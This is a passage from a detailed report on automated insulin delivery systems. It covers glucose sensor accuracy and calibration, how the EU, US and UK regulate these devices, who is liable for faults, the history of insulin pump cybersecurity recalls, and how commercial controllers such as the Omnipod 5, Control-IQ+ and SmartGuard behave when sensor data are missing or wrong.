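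A sensor can have production faults even after the FDA has authorized it. *International clinical opinion on transparency, standardisation, and calibration alignment*, by Pemberton, Andrews and colleagues, lists Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus among the sensors that the FDA has authorized for treatment decisions without a fingerstick. Both still needed a recall for false low readings, which Abbott linked to 860 serious injuries. The FDA requires controls at manufacture and release, but they failed to catch this fault. A clinical study is also unlikely to catch one like it. If 100 people each wear one sensor, and a fault affects one sensor in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that nobody in the study has a faulty one. If the fault begins in a later production lot, the study cannot catch it.

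Authentication doesn't catch a sensor from a bad lot either, because the sensor is genuine. A controller could refuse readings from sensors with recalled serial numbers, but the FDA's examples of information that connected devices must share do not include recall status. People therefore have to hear about the recall and check for themselves.

The requirement about out-of-bounds data has a similar limit. It protects against values the system should never receive, such as a negative glucose level. But a reading of 210 mg/dL from a failing sensor is within bounds, and so is each reading that follows it.

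Pemberton and colleagues explain that sensors can disagree even when none is faulty, because manufacturers calibrate them against different kinds of blood sample. Glucose in capillary blood, from a fingertip, is about 10% higher on average than in blood from a vein, and the gap can reach about 30% after a meal. Sensors calibrated against different samples therefore disagree in a consistent direction, and one person wearing three leading sensors can get time-in-range results that differ by up to 10%.

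A sensor that always read 10% too low would pass every percentage rule in the FDA's table. With that sensor and a target of 120 mg/dL, the controller would hold true glucose at about 133 mg/dL. If the sensor always read 10% too high, the controller would hold it at about 109. The screen would show 120 in both cases. Pemberton and colleagues conclude that AID algorithms cannot detect or correct this kind of bias, because they adapt to whatever values they receive.

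There is some indirect evidence that the effect is real. Average sensor glucose at the end of different AID trials differed by up to about 27 mg/dL, but HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months, differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Pemberton and colleagues think calibration is an important part of the explanation, though differences between algorithms may also contribute. For most people, a bias of this size matters more for long-term health than for immediate safety. The margin for error is smaller in pregnancy, where glucose targets are tighter.

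Regulators still expect people to catch errors that these devices miss. Torimoto and Okada note that international guidelines recommend a fingerstick when the reading does not match a person's symptoms and, in certain high-risk situations, even with an iCGM. The FDA's special controls do not require the controller to prompt for one.

### Are Europe's requirements too loose?

CGMs in the European Union need a CE mark under the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, a process described in the International Diabetes Federation's *Guaranteeing the quality of continuous glucose monitors in Europe* (2025). An independent organization called a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews its technical documents. A clinical investigation is required only if no equivalent CGM already has a CE mark. The EU has no guidance on how accurate a CGM must be or how to test it, so the notified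 body has to judge each manufacturer's evidence without a common standard.

Three cases have made this an active dispute. In 2022 an Italian region withdrew a CE-marked CGM that it had bought through a public tender, because the sensor was inaccurate at low and high glucose, and 20,000 people went back to fingersticks. In 2024 British diabetes specialists warned about a CE-marked AID system from Medtrum, citing a lack of published evidence and concerns about sensor accuracy that had in some cases led to people going to hospital. *Diabetes community calls for quality standards for continuous glucose monitoring devices* (Giorgino, Battelino and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases. The International Diabetes Federation reports that in 2025 Portugal's medicines regulator suspended the use of a closed-loop system after finding large differences between its glucose values and fingerstick values.

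These cases show that CE marking has let through devices that doctors or regulators later found unsafe, but not how common the problem is. Giorgino and colleagues themselves say that most CGMs sold in Europe are safe and perform well. There is stronger evidence that the public data on some CE-marked sensors are inadequate. Pemberton and colleagues list 12 sensors that have a CE mark for dosing without a fingerstick but no FDA authorization. For six of them, the public data were not good enough to assess bias across glucose ranges. Four had approval from the age of two with published data only from adults. All 12 FDA-authorized sensors on their list had enough public data to assess bias. An EU database could hold this evidence, but Pemberton and colleagues do not expect the public to have full access before 2030.

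Manufacturers disagree about whether the CE mark is enough. MedTech Europe (2025), a trade association, maintains that the CE marking system already ensures that these devices are safe and perform well. Abbott, whose sensors have FDA clearance, advises UK clinicians in its marketing document *Uncompromising Quality* to look for a sensor with iCGM status as well as a CE mark, arguing that the CE mark has no minimum standard for accuracy. A rule that its products already meet would suit Abbott, and several of the doctors who signed the call for EU standards have received fees from Abbott or Dexcom. These interests are a reason to look at the proposed standard closely, though they don't make the argument wrong.

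European experts have proposed a standard called "eCGM", which borrows heavily from the American rules. According to *Consensus statement on standardizing CGM evaluation metrics in Latin America*, a typical study under this proposal would involve about 100 people, each attending the clinic for three ten-hour visits with a blood sample every 15 minutes. That gives about 12,000 pairs of sensor and blood readings. Guido Freckmann, a German specialist in diabetes technology, agrees that a CE mark doesn't guarantee quality but objects to eCGM. According to show notes for the podcast The Glucose Never Lies, he argues that it could hand the market to a few companies without fixing the accuracy problems.

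He argues in part that a percentage means little without a fixed test. A sensor's errors grow when glucose changes quickly, so a manufacturer that keeps glucose fairly steady during its study will get better figures. Pemberton and colleagues note that most of the main approval studies used slow changes, averaging about 0.8 mg/dL per minute. A working group of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine recommends faster swings, of at least 1.0 to 1.2 mg/dL per minute, produced by a meal followed by an insulin correction. It also recommends fingertip blood as the common reference and at least 100 adults in each study, 80% of them with type 1 diabetes. Pemberton and colleagues expect that some sensors that passed the American test would miss some of that test's thresholds under these conditions.

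Europe's requirements are too loose in that no one outside the process can tell what a CE-marked sensor has been shown to do. Adopting the American figures would help, as would publishing the studies, which would be quicker. But neither would have prevented the injuries linked to Abbott's false low readings, because those sensors were of types that had already met the American standard.

The United Kingdom accepts CE marks, and manufacturers could sell CGMs there without an initial national assessment, according to an earlier review by Pemberton. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, can demand a manufacturer's data. Pemberton and colleagues report that clinicians formally asked it to do so for a sensor and AID system approved from the age of two. The MHRA declined, saying it would use those powers if it needed to for monitoring after sale. The system was on the health service's national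 price list at the time. For now, clinicians rely partly on comparison charts that specialist nurses maintain. DTN-UK's *DTN UK statement on the assessment of accuracy for CGM systems* recommends these charts until better regulation arrives.

BSI's *PAS 2600:2025 Continuous glucose monitoring systems* (2025), a new specification from the British standards body, covers accuracy, clinical data and cybersecurity, but it has no legal force unless a regulator or buyer requires it. Since June 16, 2025, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days, according to BSI's *Prepare for PMS requirements* (2025). In late 2025 the British government was also preparing to rely on approvals from the United States, Canada and Australia, and to consult on recognizing CE marks indefinitely, according to *Regulatory round up Oct Nov 2025* (2025) from ABHI, a British industry association.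 Adopting both would make FDA-cleared sensors easier to sell in Britain, but it would not raise the minimum standard, because the CE route would stay open.

### Who answers for a fault?

When one company makes the sensor and another makes the controller, a patient with a wrong dose may not know whom to call. The FDA requires the controller's manufacturer to have a plan that divides complaint handling, injury reporting and fault investigation between itself and the makers of the connected devices. In the recalls described earlier, the company with the defective part took responsibility. Abbott recalled its sensors, and Tandem corrected its software even when the defect appeared only with Dexcom's G7.

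Compensation is harder to settle. Novacheck and colleagues, who wrote their paper to help manufacturers limit their legal risk, explain that companies in a closed system can agree in advance who will pay, while makers of fully interoperable parts may have no contract with each other. An injured patient's lawyers then have an incentive to sue every company. Most states have abolished or limited a rule that let a patient collect the whole sum from any one of them. Under that rule, a sensor maker that was 10% at fault for a $1 million loss could have had to pay all of it and then try to recover $900,000 from the others.

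The move to Class II may also have made manufacturers easier to sue. The US Supreme Court has held that the detailed approval of a Class III device generally blocks state-law claims that the device should have been safer, and that the ordinary Class II review generally does not. Devices with special controls fall between the two, because the FDA has set requirements specific to their type. In 2019 Novacheck and colleagues thought these controls might protect manufacturers, but courts had not yet ruled on this for AID devices.

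They also recommend a secure log as the best way to find out which device failed. A log can show that a pump failed to carry out a command or that a controller sent the same one twice. It is much less useful when the sensor was wrong. In the worked example, the controller's log would show a command for extra insulin and the pump's log would show that it delivered the dose, with no malfunction in either device. The FDA's minimum list of events for the controller to record doesn't include the glucose readings behind its commands, though a manufacturer can choose to keep them. Even with those readings, an investigator would need a blood measurement from the same hour to prove that the sensor was at fault.

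## How have regulators and manufacturers dealt with deliberate interference?

Since 2011, researchers have shown several times that an outsider could take control of an insulin pump or falsify a glucose sensor's readings. Manufacturers could not repair some of the pumps already in use, so they warned customers and offered replacements. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new connected devices to plan for security flaws before sale. In their insulin pump notices from 2018 to 2022, neither the FDA nor Medtronic reported that an attack had harmed a patient.

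### From the laboratory to the first notice

Niu and Lam trace the research back to July 2011, when Li and colleagues found that a commercial insulin system used no standard cryptography on its radio link. An outsider who worked out the message format could read messages, repeat them or write new ones, and the pump accepted commands without authentication. At a security conference in 2012, an engineer showed that someone at a distance could make a pump deliver a fatal dose. In 2016, Marin and colleagues found that another system also used no standard cryptography on the links between the pump and all its accessories.

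The first Medtronic notice that Niu and Lam list came in August 2018, seven years after the first paper. It covered remote controls that let users of MiniMed 508 and Paradigm pumps give a bolus without touching the pump. The pumps could accept a copy of an old, genuine command as a new one, a weakness called replay. Medtronic expanded the recall in October 2021, when the FDA still knew of no harm to patients, according to MedTech Dive.

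### The recalls of 2019 and 2022

The weakness behind the 2019 recall extended beyond the remote control. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (June 27, 2019) warned that an unauthorized person nearby could connect to a MiniMed 508 or Paradigm pump and change its settings, making it deliver too much insulin or stop delivering it. The FDA knew of no patient harm. The American College of Physicians' *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019) reported that about 4,000 US patients might be affected.

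Medtronic could not update these pumps, so the FDA advised people to replace them. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that owners could exchange theirs for a newer model at a discounted $399 until the end of the year. In the meantime, the FDA told patients to keep the pump within their control, keep its serial number private, watch their glucose and cancel any bolus they had not asked for. It also told them to connect the pump only to Medtronic products, which ruled out the open-source systems that some people were running on these pumps.

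The recall has moved slowly. In January 2023, three and a half years after the first warning, Medtronic wrote to owners again in *Urgent* (2023). The FDA's record for one of the models, *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT522K Insulin Pump* (2020), gives the cause as "device design" and lists the recall as still open. ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, warns that people who use diabetes devices at home may overlook, misunderstand or ignore recall notices. The remedy depends on patients replacing their pumps, so it has no effect for those who don't act on the notice.

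The second recall, in September 2022, covered 399,651 pumps in Medtronic's MiniMed 600 series, which includes the 670G, the first AID system to be approved. Medtronic found the problem in its own testing, according to the trade publication MassDevice. A flaw in the protocol the pump uses to communicate with its accessories could let an outsider trigger a bolus or slow or stop insulin delivery. According to Reuters' *FDA warns of cybersecurity risk with certain Medtronic insulin pumps* (2022), the outsider would have to gain access while the pump was pairing with another component.

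Medtronic told pump users in a 2022 letter, *MiniMed™ 600 Series Pump System Communication Issue*, that it had no evidence of such interference. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed 600 Series Insulin Pump Systems* (2022), the company asked users to pair devices only in private and to turn off the "Remote Bolus" feature, which was on by default even for people who had never used it. Turning off the feature prevents remote boluses but does not change the protocol, and the FDA record lists no software update among the remedies.

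### Forged commands and forged readings

An AID system has a better chance of limiting the damage from a forged command sent to the pump than from a forged reading sent to the controller. Suppose an outsider makes a pump deliver 3 U to someone with a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit. Glucose will fall by 120 mg/dL, but the sensor will still show the fall and the low-glucose alarm will sound. If the pump records the bolus, the controller will also count it as insulin on board and stop the basal supply. At a basal rate of 1 U an hour, each hour without basal insulin eventually offsets only 40 mg/dL of the fall, so the person will probably need sugar, but the alarm gives them a chance to take it.

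Forged readings make the controller itself calculate the overdose, and they can also keep the alarm silent. The faulty sensor in the worked example turned a safe glucose level into hypoglycemia in a similar way, but an attacker could choose the size and timing of the error. Niu and Lam also warn of subtler attacks that keep every reading and dose within normal limits while harming a particular patient. These would require detailed knowledge of both the controller and the patient, as well as access to the radio link.

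The public evidence is much stronger for forged commands. Niu and Lam list 16 documented attacks or weaknesses, published between 2011 and 2024. Only two are from Medtronic notices, both about weaknesses that could let an outsider control a pump's insulin delivery. The other 14 are from research papers, 11 experimental and three theoretical. Li and Marin and their colleagues experimented on commercial insulin systems.

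In 2017, Reverberi and Oswald gave the clearest demonstration of forged readings on a commercial sensor, using the Dexcom G4, an older CGM. Its radio protocol used no cryptography, so an outsider could track the wearer, block the signal or send false readings. The researchers also designed a protocol with encryption and authentication.

Most of the other work on forged readings used simulated patients, stored data or experimental software. In 2021 Kashyap and colleagues found that arbitrary changes to the input shifted the output of a glucose-prediction program by 10 to 20 mg/dL, about the size of an ordinary sensor error. Chang and colleagues (2024) tested a controller based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to dose by trial and error. A false reading of 400 mg/dL caused hypoglycemia in more than 40% of cases within a few hours, and even errors of 1 mg/dL did harm out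 of proportion to their size over time. These results are warnings about learned controllers, but they are weaker evidence about the products people wear, most of which use model predictive control and have dose limits.

In the 2022 recall of the MiniMed 600 system, Medtronic told users not to accept, calibrate with or bolus from any blood glucose reading they had not taken themselves. The system includes a fingerstick meter that sends its results to the pump, and the warning suggests that Medtronic thought a forged result could reach the pump, though neither it nor the FDA reported that this had ever happened.

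### Current rules in the United States and Europe

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, has applied to new device submissions since March 29, 2023. It covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's premarket guidance, treats a Bluetooth radio or a USB port as enough to meet the internet condition, even if the manufacturer never meant the device to go online. Under that interpretation, the section covers essentially every current AID component.

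The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, including coordinated disclosure, in which outside researchers report a flaw privately and the company then makes it public. The manufacturer must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide a software bill of materials, which lists every software component in the device. It must release updates on a regular schedule for known flaws it judges unacceptable, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks.

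These duties begin when a manufacturer submits a device to the FDA, or a change that needs a new submission. They do not cover a pump sold years ago whose maker submits nothing new, so section 524B would not have fixed the MiniMed 508.

The FDA's current guidance dates from February 3, 2026. It replaced the June 2025 version of *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, which had updated one from 2023. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the 2026 revisions include changes to match the FDA's new quality management regulation. The guidance is not binding, but parts of it explain legal requirements.

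In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA identifies the link between a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) and an automated insulin pump as one where falsified data could harm a patient. It recommends that manufacturers work out who might attack a device and how, assume that hospital networks are hostile, and submit the results of tests in which experts try to break in. The protections it expects depend on what the device is connected to. A simple thermometer needs few if it stands alone, but many more if it is part of a safety-critical control loop. Similarly, falsified CGM readings become more dangerous once a controller doses from them without asking the user.

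The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation requires that devices have the necessary protections and not fail because of security attacks. MDCG 2019-16, guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, explains how manufacturers can comply, but Niu and Lam find it less detailed than the FDA's guidance. In both the EU and the US, the manufacturer decides which threats to consider and how to protect against them, subject to the regulator's review. Niu and Lam object that neither system formally provides for independent testing of how well a product resists attack. The Diabetes Technology Society, a nonprofit, wrote the DTSec standard partly to fill this gap.

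Coordinated disclosure of security flaws is now public. In a notice updated in May 2026, Medtronic thanks two outside researchers by name for reporting flaws in a home patient monitor. The US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also published an advisory on them.

### What each safeguard can do

Authentication lets a device check that a message came from a sender it already trusts. The FDA's rule for controllers requires it when devices pair, and it would block commands like those Li and colleagues forged in 2011. Authentication fails if an attacker obtains the cryptographic key or gains access while the devices are still establishing trust. The 2022 recall involved a weakness at that stage.

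The FDA recommends designing devices so that breaking into one never reveals the keys of others. It also advises against using serial numbers as keys, because patients may disclose them, for instance during a recall. In 2019 the FDA had to ask MiniMed owners to keep their serial numbers private, so the newer advice shifts responsibility from patients to designers.

Two kinds of integrity check can show whether a message changed on its way. An error-detecting code works like the last digit of a credit card number, which a shop can calculate from the others to catch a typing mistake. It is good at catching errors from radio noise, but an attacker who alters the message can calculate a new code to match, so the FDA tells manufacturers not to rely on such codes for security. A cryptographic check depends on a secret key, so an outsider can't produce a valid one. To stop an attacker from resending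 an old message, each message also needs something unique, such as a number that the sender uses only once.

A message can pass all of these checks and still carry a wrong value, such as a false low from one of the recalled Abbott sensors. The FDA notes that cryptographic schemes "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity". An attacker can also interfere with the measurement itself. In 2016 Park and colleagues made an infusion pump deliver up to 3.33 times the intended amount of fluid by disturbing one of its sensors from outside. The FDA also recommends checking that incoming values fall within safe limits, but this stops only extreme values.

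Stronger checks also have drawbacks. Niu and Lam report that when Marin and colleagues added security to an insulin system's messages, authentication used more energy than encryption because it made each message longer. The extra energy use matters for a small battery-powered sensor that transmits every few minutes. If a genuine reading fails the check, the controller loses good data. The FDA asks manufacturers to decide in advance how a device will respond when authentication fails, and to weigh benefits and risks before letting a suspected attack interrupt normal functions, since stopping insulin can itself be dangerous.

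An accurate software inventory lets a manufacturer quickly find which of its products contain a flawed shared component. The SweynTooth flaws, for example, were in software from several Bluetooth chip makers and potentially affected a broad range of medical devices. The inventory doesn't fix the flaw, and it doesn't help with undiscovered mistakes in the manufacturer's own code.

An update plan addresses the problem that left MiniMed 508 owners with no remedy except a new pump. The FDA advises manufacturers to build in spare storage and processing power for future fixes. Updates must be authenticated, because anyone who can forge one can control the device. Even an authenticated update can introduce faults. Tandem's recall over miscalculated glucose trends involved a new version of its pump software, and authentication would not have caught the defect.

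### How much weight do attacks deserve?

In October 2021, the FDA posted updates on two Medtronic recalls on the same day. MedTech Dive reported that one involved a faulty ring on nearly 500,000 MiniMed 600 pumps, which the agency had linked to 26,421 complaints, 2,175 injuries and one death. The other was the recall of the remote controls, with no known harm. More recently, more than 2,000 serious injuries have been linked to two accidental faults, the Tandem Mobi's false blockage alarms and the Abbott sensors' false low readings. If recorded harm were the only guide, nearly all effort would go into preventing accidents.

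Security measures have also had drawbacks for patients. Some lost the convenience of the remote bolus, and others had to pay for a new pump when the old one still worked. An FDA official quoted in 24x7, a trade magazine, defended the 2019 warning by calling the risk of harm "significant" if nobody addressed the weakness. The official also stressed that wireless devices can make care safer, more convenient and more timely, so a warning that frightened people away from them could also cause harm.

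In its 2026 guidance, the FDA argues that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a security incident from past data, because security failures can be deliberate or accidental and are therefore hard to predict. It asks manufacturers to consider how easy a flaw would be to exploit, and to expect that this will get easier as the device ages. The FDA put both the 2019 and 2022 recalls in Class II, although its own warnings mention severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis. Class II includes products for which the chance of serious harm is remote, which is probably why the FDA chose it. If so, the FDA made the kind of likelihood judgment that its guidance treats as unreliable.

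The absence of recorded attacks is limited evidence that none have occurred, because an attack might leave little trace. Severe hypoglycemia is common enough in people who take insulin that few doctors would suspect a crime, and a pump's history may show a bolus without showing who sent it. Niu and Lam report that current products mostly watch for extreme values and that user manuals leave other monitoring to patients, who can't do it while asleep. The FDA now recommends that devices log suspicious events and store the logs elsewhere for investigators. Its 2019 rules already require controllers to keep logs, but older equipment predates the rules.

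If investigators recognized and reported only one attack in 20, the chance of hearing about none of ten attacks would be 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. For 100 attacks, it would be 0.6%. Even if they recognized only one in 100, the chance of missing all of 1,248 attacks, one for each injury linked to the Mobi alarms, would be about four in a million. The lack of reports therefore can't rule out a handful of attacks, but it is good evidence that attacks have injured far fewer people than accidental faults have.

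That conclusion applies only to the past. The weaknesses of 2018 and 2019 required an attacker to be near the patient, and someone that close who wants to hurt one person usually has simpler ways to do it. A flaw in a phone app or a manufacturer's server could reach many people at once, and a single such attack could outweigh years without incident. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe how their designs would prevent harm to many patients at once, which seems the right priority.

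Recorded harm is a good guide to what to fix first in devices already in use, and accidental faults should usually take priority there. It is a poor guide for devices still in design, because a missing protection may be impossible to add later, as it was on the MiniMed 508. Some security features are also useful even without an attacker. Logs help investigators reconstruct accidents, and secure pump updates can deliver any kind of correction, such as Tandem's fix for the false motor failures on its Mobi pumps.

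## What do commercial controllers do when glucose data are missing or implausible?

When glucose readings stop for about 20 minutes, most commercial controllers stop adjusting insulin and deliver a fixed basal rate until readings resume. Controllers have weaker protection against incorrect readings. They rely on limits to the automatic dose, alarms that sound when insulin seems to have no effect, and patients checking their glucose with a fingerstick meter.

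### Omnipod 5, step by step

The Omnipod 5 is a tubeless pump, or "Pod", that sticks to the skin. Its controller runs on the Pod, so automated dosing continues when the user's phone is out of range. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) describes what the Pod does when it stops receiving glucose readings.

For the first 20 minutes without glucose readings, the Pod stays in its normal automated mode. Insulet's patent *Safety constraints for a control algorithm based drug delivery system* describes one way to cover this gap. For up to three missed readings, the program keeps dosing from the forecast it made when the last reading arrived. The Pod on sale may work differently.

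After 20 minutes without glucose data, the Pod enters a state called "Automated: Limited". Every five minutes it compares the basal rate the user has programmed for that time of day with an "adaptive rate", which it calculates from the user's total insulin over recent weeks, and delivers the lower of the two. The FDA's 2022 clearance summary, reproduced on the website Innolitics, confirms that users in this state receive no more than their programmed basal insulin.

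If the Pod had already paused insulin when contact was lost, it extends the pause to one hour in total, then starts the lower rate. An alarm also alerts the user to the missing readings after an hour. The Limited state has no time limit and ends when a valid glucose value arrives. Full automated dosing then resumes without a fingerstick. The restart has its own risks, as shown by Tandem's recall over trends miscalculated across data gaps.

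Taking the lower of two rates protects against a programmed rate that is too high, but not against one that is too low. After the first Pod, the programmed rate has no effect on normal automated dosing, so an out-of-date setting can go unnoticed until the sensor drops out. If a child's parents programmed 0.4 U an hour two years ago and the child now needs 0.8 U, the child would get half the basal insulin needed during an outage.

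### How the other systems fall back

A comparison chart by ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators, covers the Omnipod 5 and four other systems. Twiist is a newer pump that uses the Loop controller.

| System | What triggers the fallback | What the pump then delivers | How automation ends or returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | 20 minutes without data, or insulin paused for too long | Lower of the programmed and adaptive basal rates | Returns with the data, or when the user acknowledges the alarm |
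| Tandem Control-IQ+ | 20 minutes without data | Programmed basal rate | Returns with the data |
| twiist | More than 15 minutes without data | Programmed basal rate, within 30 minutes | Returns with the data |
| Medtronic SmartGuard (MiniMed 780G) | Lost data, possible sensor inaccuracy, or a limit on maximum or minimum delivery | Fixed basal rate set by the algorithm | Ends if the user enters no fingerstick before a countdown expires, and needs one to return |
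| iLet | Lost contact with the sensor | Automated doses calculated from fingersticks the user enters | After 72 hours all insulin stops until the sensor reconnects |

The FDA requires therapy to stay safe when communication fails but lets each manufacturer decide how, so controllers respond differently. They differ mainly in whether a person has to measure glucose before automation continues. SmartGuard's rule means that someone has checked the sensor against a separate device, or at least that the pump has prompted them to. People who are asleep when the countdown expires lose automation until they wake up and take a fingerstick. Control-IQ+ restarts on its own, which is better for someone asleep if the sensor is working again but worse if it is now reporting a false value.

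The iLet depends most on its user. It has no programmed basal rate to fall back on, because the user never enters one. With regular fingersticks, it can keep dosing without a sensor for three days, far longer than the other systems can automate. It then stops all insulin delivery, which could cause ketoacidosis within hours in someone without a backup. ADCES calls a backup plan vital for longer gaps. The iLet displays the user's recent daily doses, which can help in calculating injections.

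The Omnipod 5 cannot track insulin that the user injects, so if someone injects during an outage and then returns to automated mode, the controller's estimate of insulin on board leaves out the injected dose. Insulet tells users to ask their clinician how long to wait before returning to automated mode.

### Why no fallback is safe in every case

Stopping insulin is the right response when a person is heading for a low, but only for an hour or two. Medtronic applies such a limit in Predictive Low Glucose, a separate feature that works when SmartGuard is off. According to the 2026 clearance documents on Innolitics, it suspends insulin when glucose is at or approaching a preset low limit. The suspension lasts at least 30 minutes, unless the user ends it, and at most two hours. Insulin then resumes automatically, so a sensor stuck on a low value can't keep the pump off continuously all night.

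The programmed basal rate is designed to keep glucose steady in someone who has not eaten recently and has no extra insulin on board, and it is wrong for anyone else. For example, three people each have a basal rate of 1 U an hour, a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit and an insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio of 1 U for every 10 g. Each person's last reading is 130 mg/dL, and their sensors then send no data for four hours. The table shows where each person's glucose would eventually settle if nobody intervened.

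| Situation when readings stop | Insulin off for 4 hours | Programmed basal rate | Insulin off for 1 hour, then basal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting, no extra insulin | 290 | 130 | 170 |
| Fasting, 2 U too much insulin on board | 210 | 50 | 90 |
| Has just eaten 30 g of carbohydrate without a bolus | 410 | 250 | 290 |

The programmed rate suits the first person but leaves the second with severe hypoglycemia. In theory, a one-hour pause offsets the second person's excess insulin, but glucose could still dip below 70 mg/dL because that insulin acts sooner than the pause does. Neither option helps the third person, who needs 3 U more. No controller in the comparison would give that insulin without glucose data or a request from the user. This is sensible because, if the person had already taken the bolus by injection, another 3 U would lower glucose by a further 120 mg/dL.

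The controller can improve on a single fixed rule by using information from before the readings stopped. In the second case, it would probably have forecast the low and paused insulin already. The Omnipod 5 would then continue the pause for up to an hour, while the other two people would go straight to basal insulin. The patent has more detailed rules, based on the last reading and the earlier forecast. If the last reading was 60 mg/dL or below, insulin stays off for 60 minutes. Between 60 and 70, the pause is 45 minutes if the forecast had indicated a suspension during the three missed readings. Above 70, it is 20 minutes, and only if the forecast had indicated a suspension in most or all of them.

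These rules depend on the last reading, which may have been false, but the harm is limited. If the last reading before the signal disappears is falsely low, the person misses an hour of basal insulin, which raises their glucose by about 40 mg/dL. If it is falsely high, the controller delivers the basal rate, which the person would have received anyway. A sensor that detects its own fault and shuts down is therefore much safer than one that keeps transmitting wrong values.

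The wait before the fallback begins is also a compromise. The Omnipod 5 and Control-IQ+ allow 20 minutes, in which a fast fall can lower glucose by 60 mg/dL. A five-minute limit would reduce this to 15 mg/dL, but every missed reading would then interrupt automation.

### When readings arrive but are wrong

If false readings keep arriving, the systems stay in normal operation and their dose limits matter more. The Omnipod 5 gives no automatic boluses, and its automatic delivery is limited to four times the adaptive rate, according to ADCES. For someone with an adaptive rate of 1 U an hour, that allows up to 3 U an hour of extra insulin. In the worked example at the start of this report, a sensor reading 60 mg/dL too high called for 1.75 U of extra insulin. The Omnipod 5 would need 35 minutes to deliver that much and would receive seven new readings in that time, so a brief error would do little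 harm.

Control-IQ+ can give an automatic correction bolus at most once an hour, and only when it predicts glucose above 180 mg/dL in 30 minutes. The earlier Control-IQ gives 60% of the calculated correction, according to guidance from Cambridge University Hospitals in England. In the worked example that would be 1.05 U, so true glucose would end at about 88 mg/dL instead of 60. This estimate leaves out the extra basal insulin that the pump gives first, and another bolus could follow an hour later if the sensor were still wrong.

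SmartGuard can give a correction every five minutes when glucose is above 120 mg/dL, and so can the iLet when glucose is above its target. Twiist adjusts only basal insulin, up to a maximum that the user programs. ADCES recommends setting the maximum at five times the highest basal rate.

Some limits restrict who may use the device. Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ Technology User Guide* (2022) warned against use by anyone who needed less than 10 U of insulin a day or weighed less than 55 pounds. A small child may have a correction factor of 200 mg/dL per unit, so an extra 0.3 U is enough to lower glucose by 60 mg/dL. The newer Control-IQ+ is for people aged two and over, according to Tandem's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology*.

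Dose limits slow an overdose but cannot rule one out, because they must allow enough insulin for real needs. Someone who eats 60 g of carbohydrate and forgets the bolus needs 6 U, which the Omnipod 5 would take at least two hours to deliver at the maximum rate above. A tighter limit would leave that person's glucose high for longer. The patent also limits delivery over time. If the program has delivered three times the basal amount over three hours, it may give no more than basal. At a basal rate of 1 U an hour, this limit would apply after 9 U, which is 6 U above basal and enough to lower glucose by 240 mg/dL. In a working system, the count of insulin on board should slow delivery long before that.

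The Omnipod 5 also checks whether its insulin is having the expected effect. If it has paused insulin or delivered the maximum for a long time and the readings have barely changed, it raises a "Check blood glucose" alarm to prompt the user to take a fingerstick. A sensor stuck at 210 mg/dL should eventually set this off, because no amount of insulin will move the reading. A sensor that always reads 60 mg/dL too high probably won't, because its readings still fall as the insulin acts. Problems other than sensor errors, such as a leaking Pod, can also trigger the alarm.

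When the alarm follows a long pause in insulin delivery, the Omnipod 5 enters the Limited state and gives basal insulin until the user responds. When it follows a long period at maximum delivery, the system prompts the user but stays in automated mode, according to ADCES. One passage in Insulet's guide suggests that both versions of the alarm trigger the Limited state, but the guide's instructions for the high alarm do not mention it. If ADCES is right, the weaker response applies to the more dangerous error, since a sensor that is stuck high can cause severe hypoglycemia in a sleeping person. The argument for the weaker response is that most long periods of maximum delivery probably reflect glucose that is really high, and cutting insulin then would make things worse.

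Insulet has recently made this alarm easier to clear. On older Pods, the user had to switch to manual mode for at least five minutes. The FDA (2025) cleared a change that lets people stay in automated mode after acknowledging the alert. Insulet made the change to improve the user experience, and it should leave fewer people in manual mode by accident. But the new procedure ends with tapping "OK", and the instructions do not include entering a fingerstick result, so users can clear the alarm without doing a fingerstick. SmartGuard has the user enter the result, which takes more effort but is a better check.

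### The patient as the last check

All these systems ultimately rely on the user to notice a false reading. Like Abbott, Insulet tells users to do a fingerstick test when the sensor's values do not match their symptoms. It also tells them to switch to manual mode if they think the values are wrong.

This check works best for a person who is awake, can feel symptoms and has a meter nearby. Parents have to judge for small children, who may not be able to describe how they feel.

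Advice that is sound when the sensor works can also be wrong when it doesn't. ADCES suggests treating a mild low with 5 to 10 g of carbohydrate instead of the traditional 15 g, because the controller will already have reduced or stopped insulin. If the sensor is reading too high, the controller may have increased insulin instead. For someone with the same settings as the three people above, 5 g raises glucose by only 20 mg/dL, while 15 g raises it by 60. A person who feels low while the screen shows a normal value therefore has good reason to take the larger amount and do a fingerstick.

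Users sometimes supply false data on purpose. ADCES warns MiniMed users not to enter "fake carbs" to get more insulin, and iLet users not to announce a meal just to bring down high glucose. Both practices raise the risk of hypoglycemia, and a false meal announcement on the iLet also distorts how the program adapts to the user's needs.

Alarms are meant to alert people who aren't watching, but they are also a burden. If an Omnipod 5 loses its sensor at the start of an eight-hour night, the first alarm sounds after an hour. A user who acknowledges each alarm could hear about eight by morning, while the phone of a user who sleeps through them would sound every 15 minutes. Most of these alarms would be harmless, since basal insulin is about right for someone who is asleep and hasn't eaten recently. Frequent harmless alarms teach people to ignore others too, including ones like the Mobi's blockage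 alarm, which stops insulin until the user responds.

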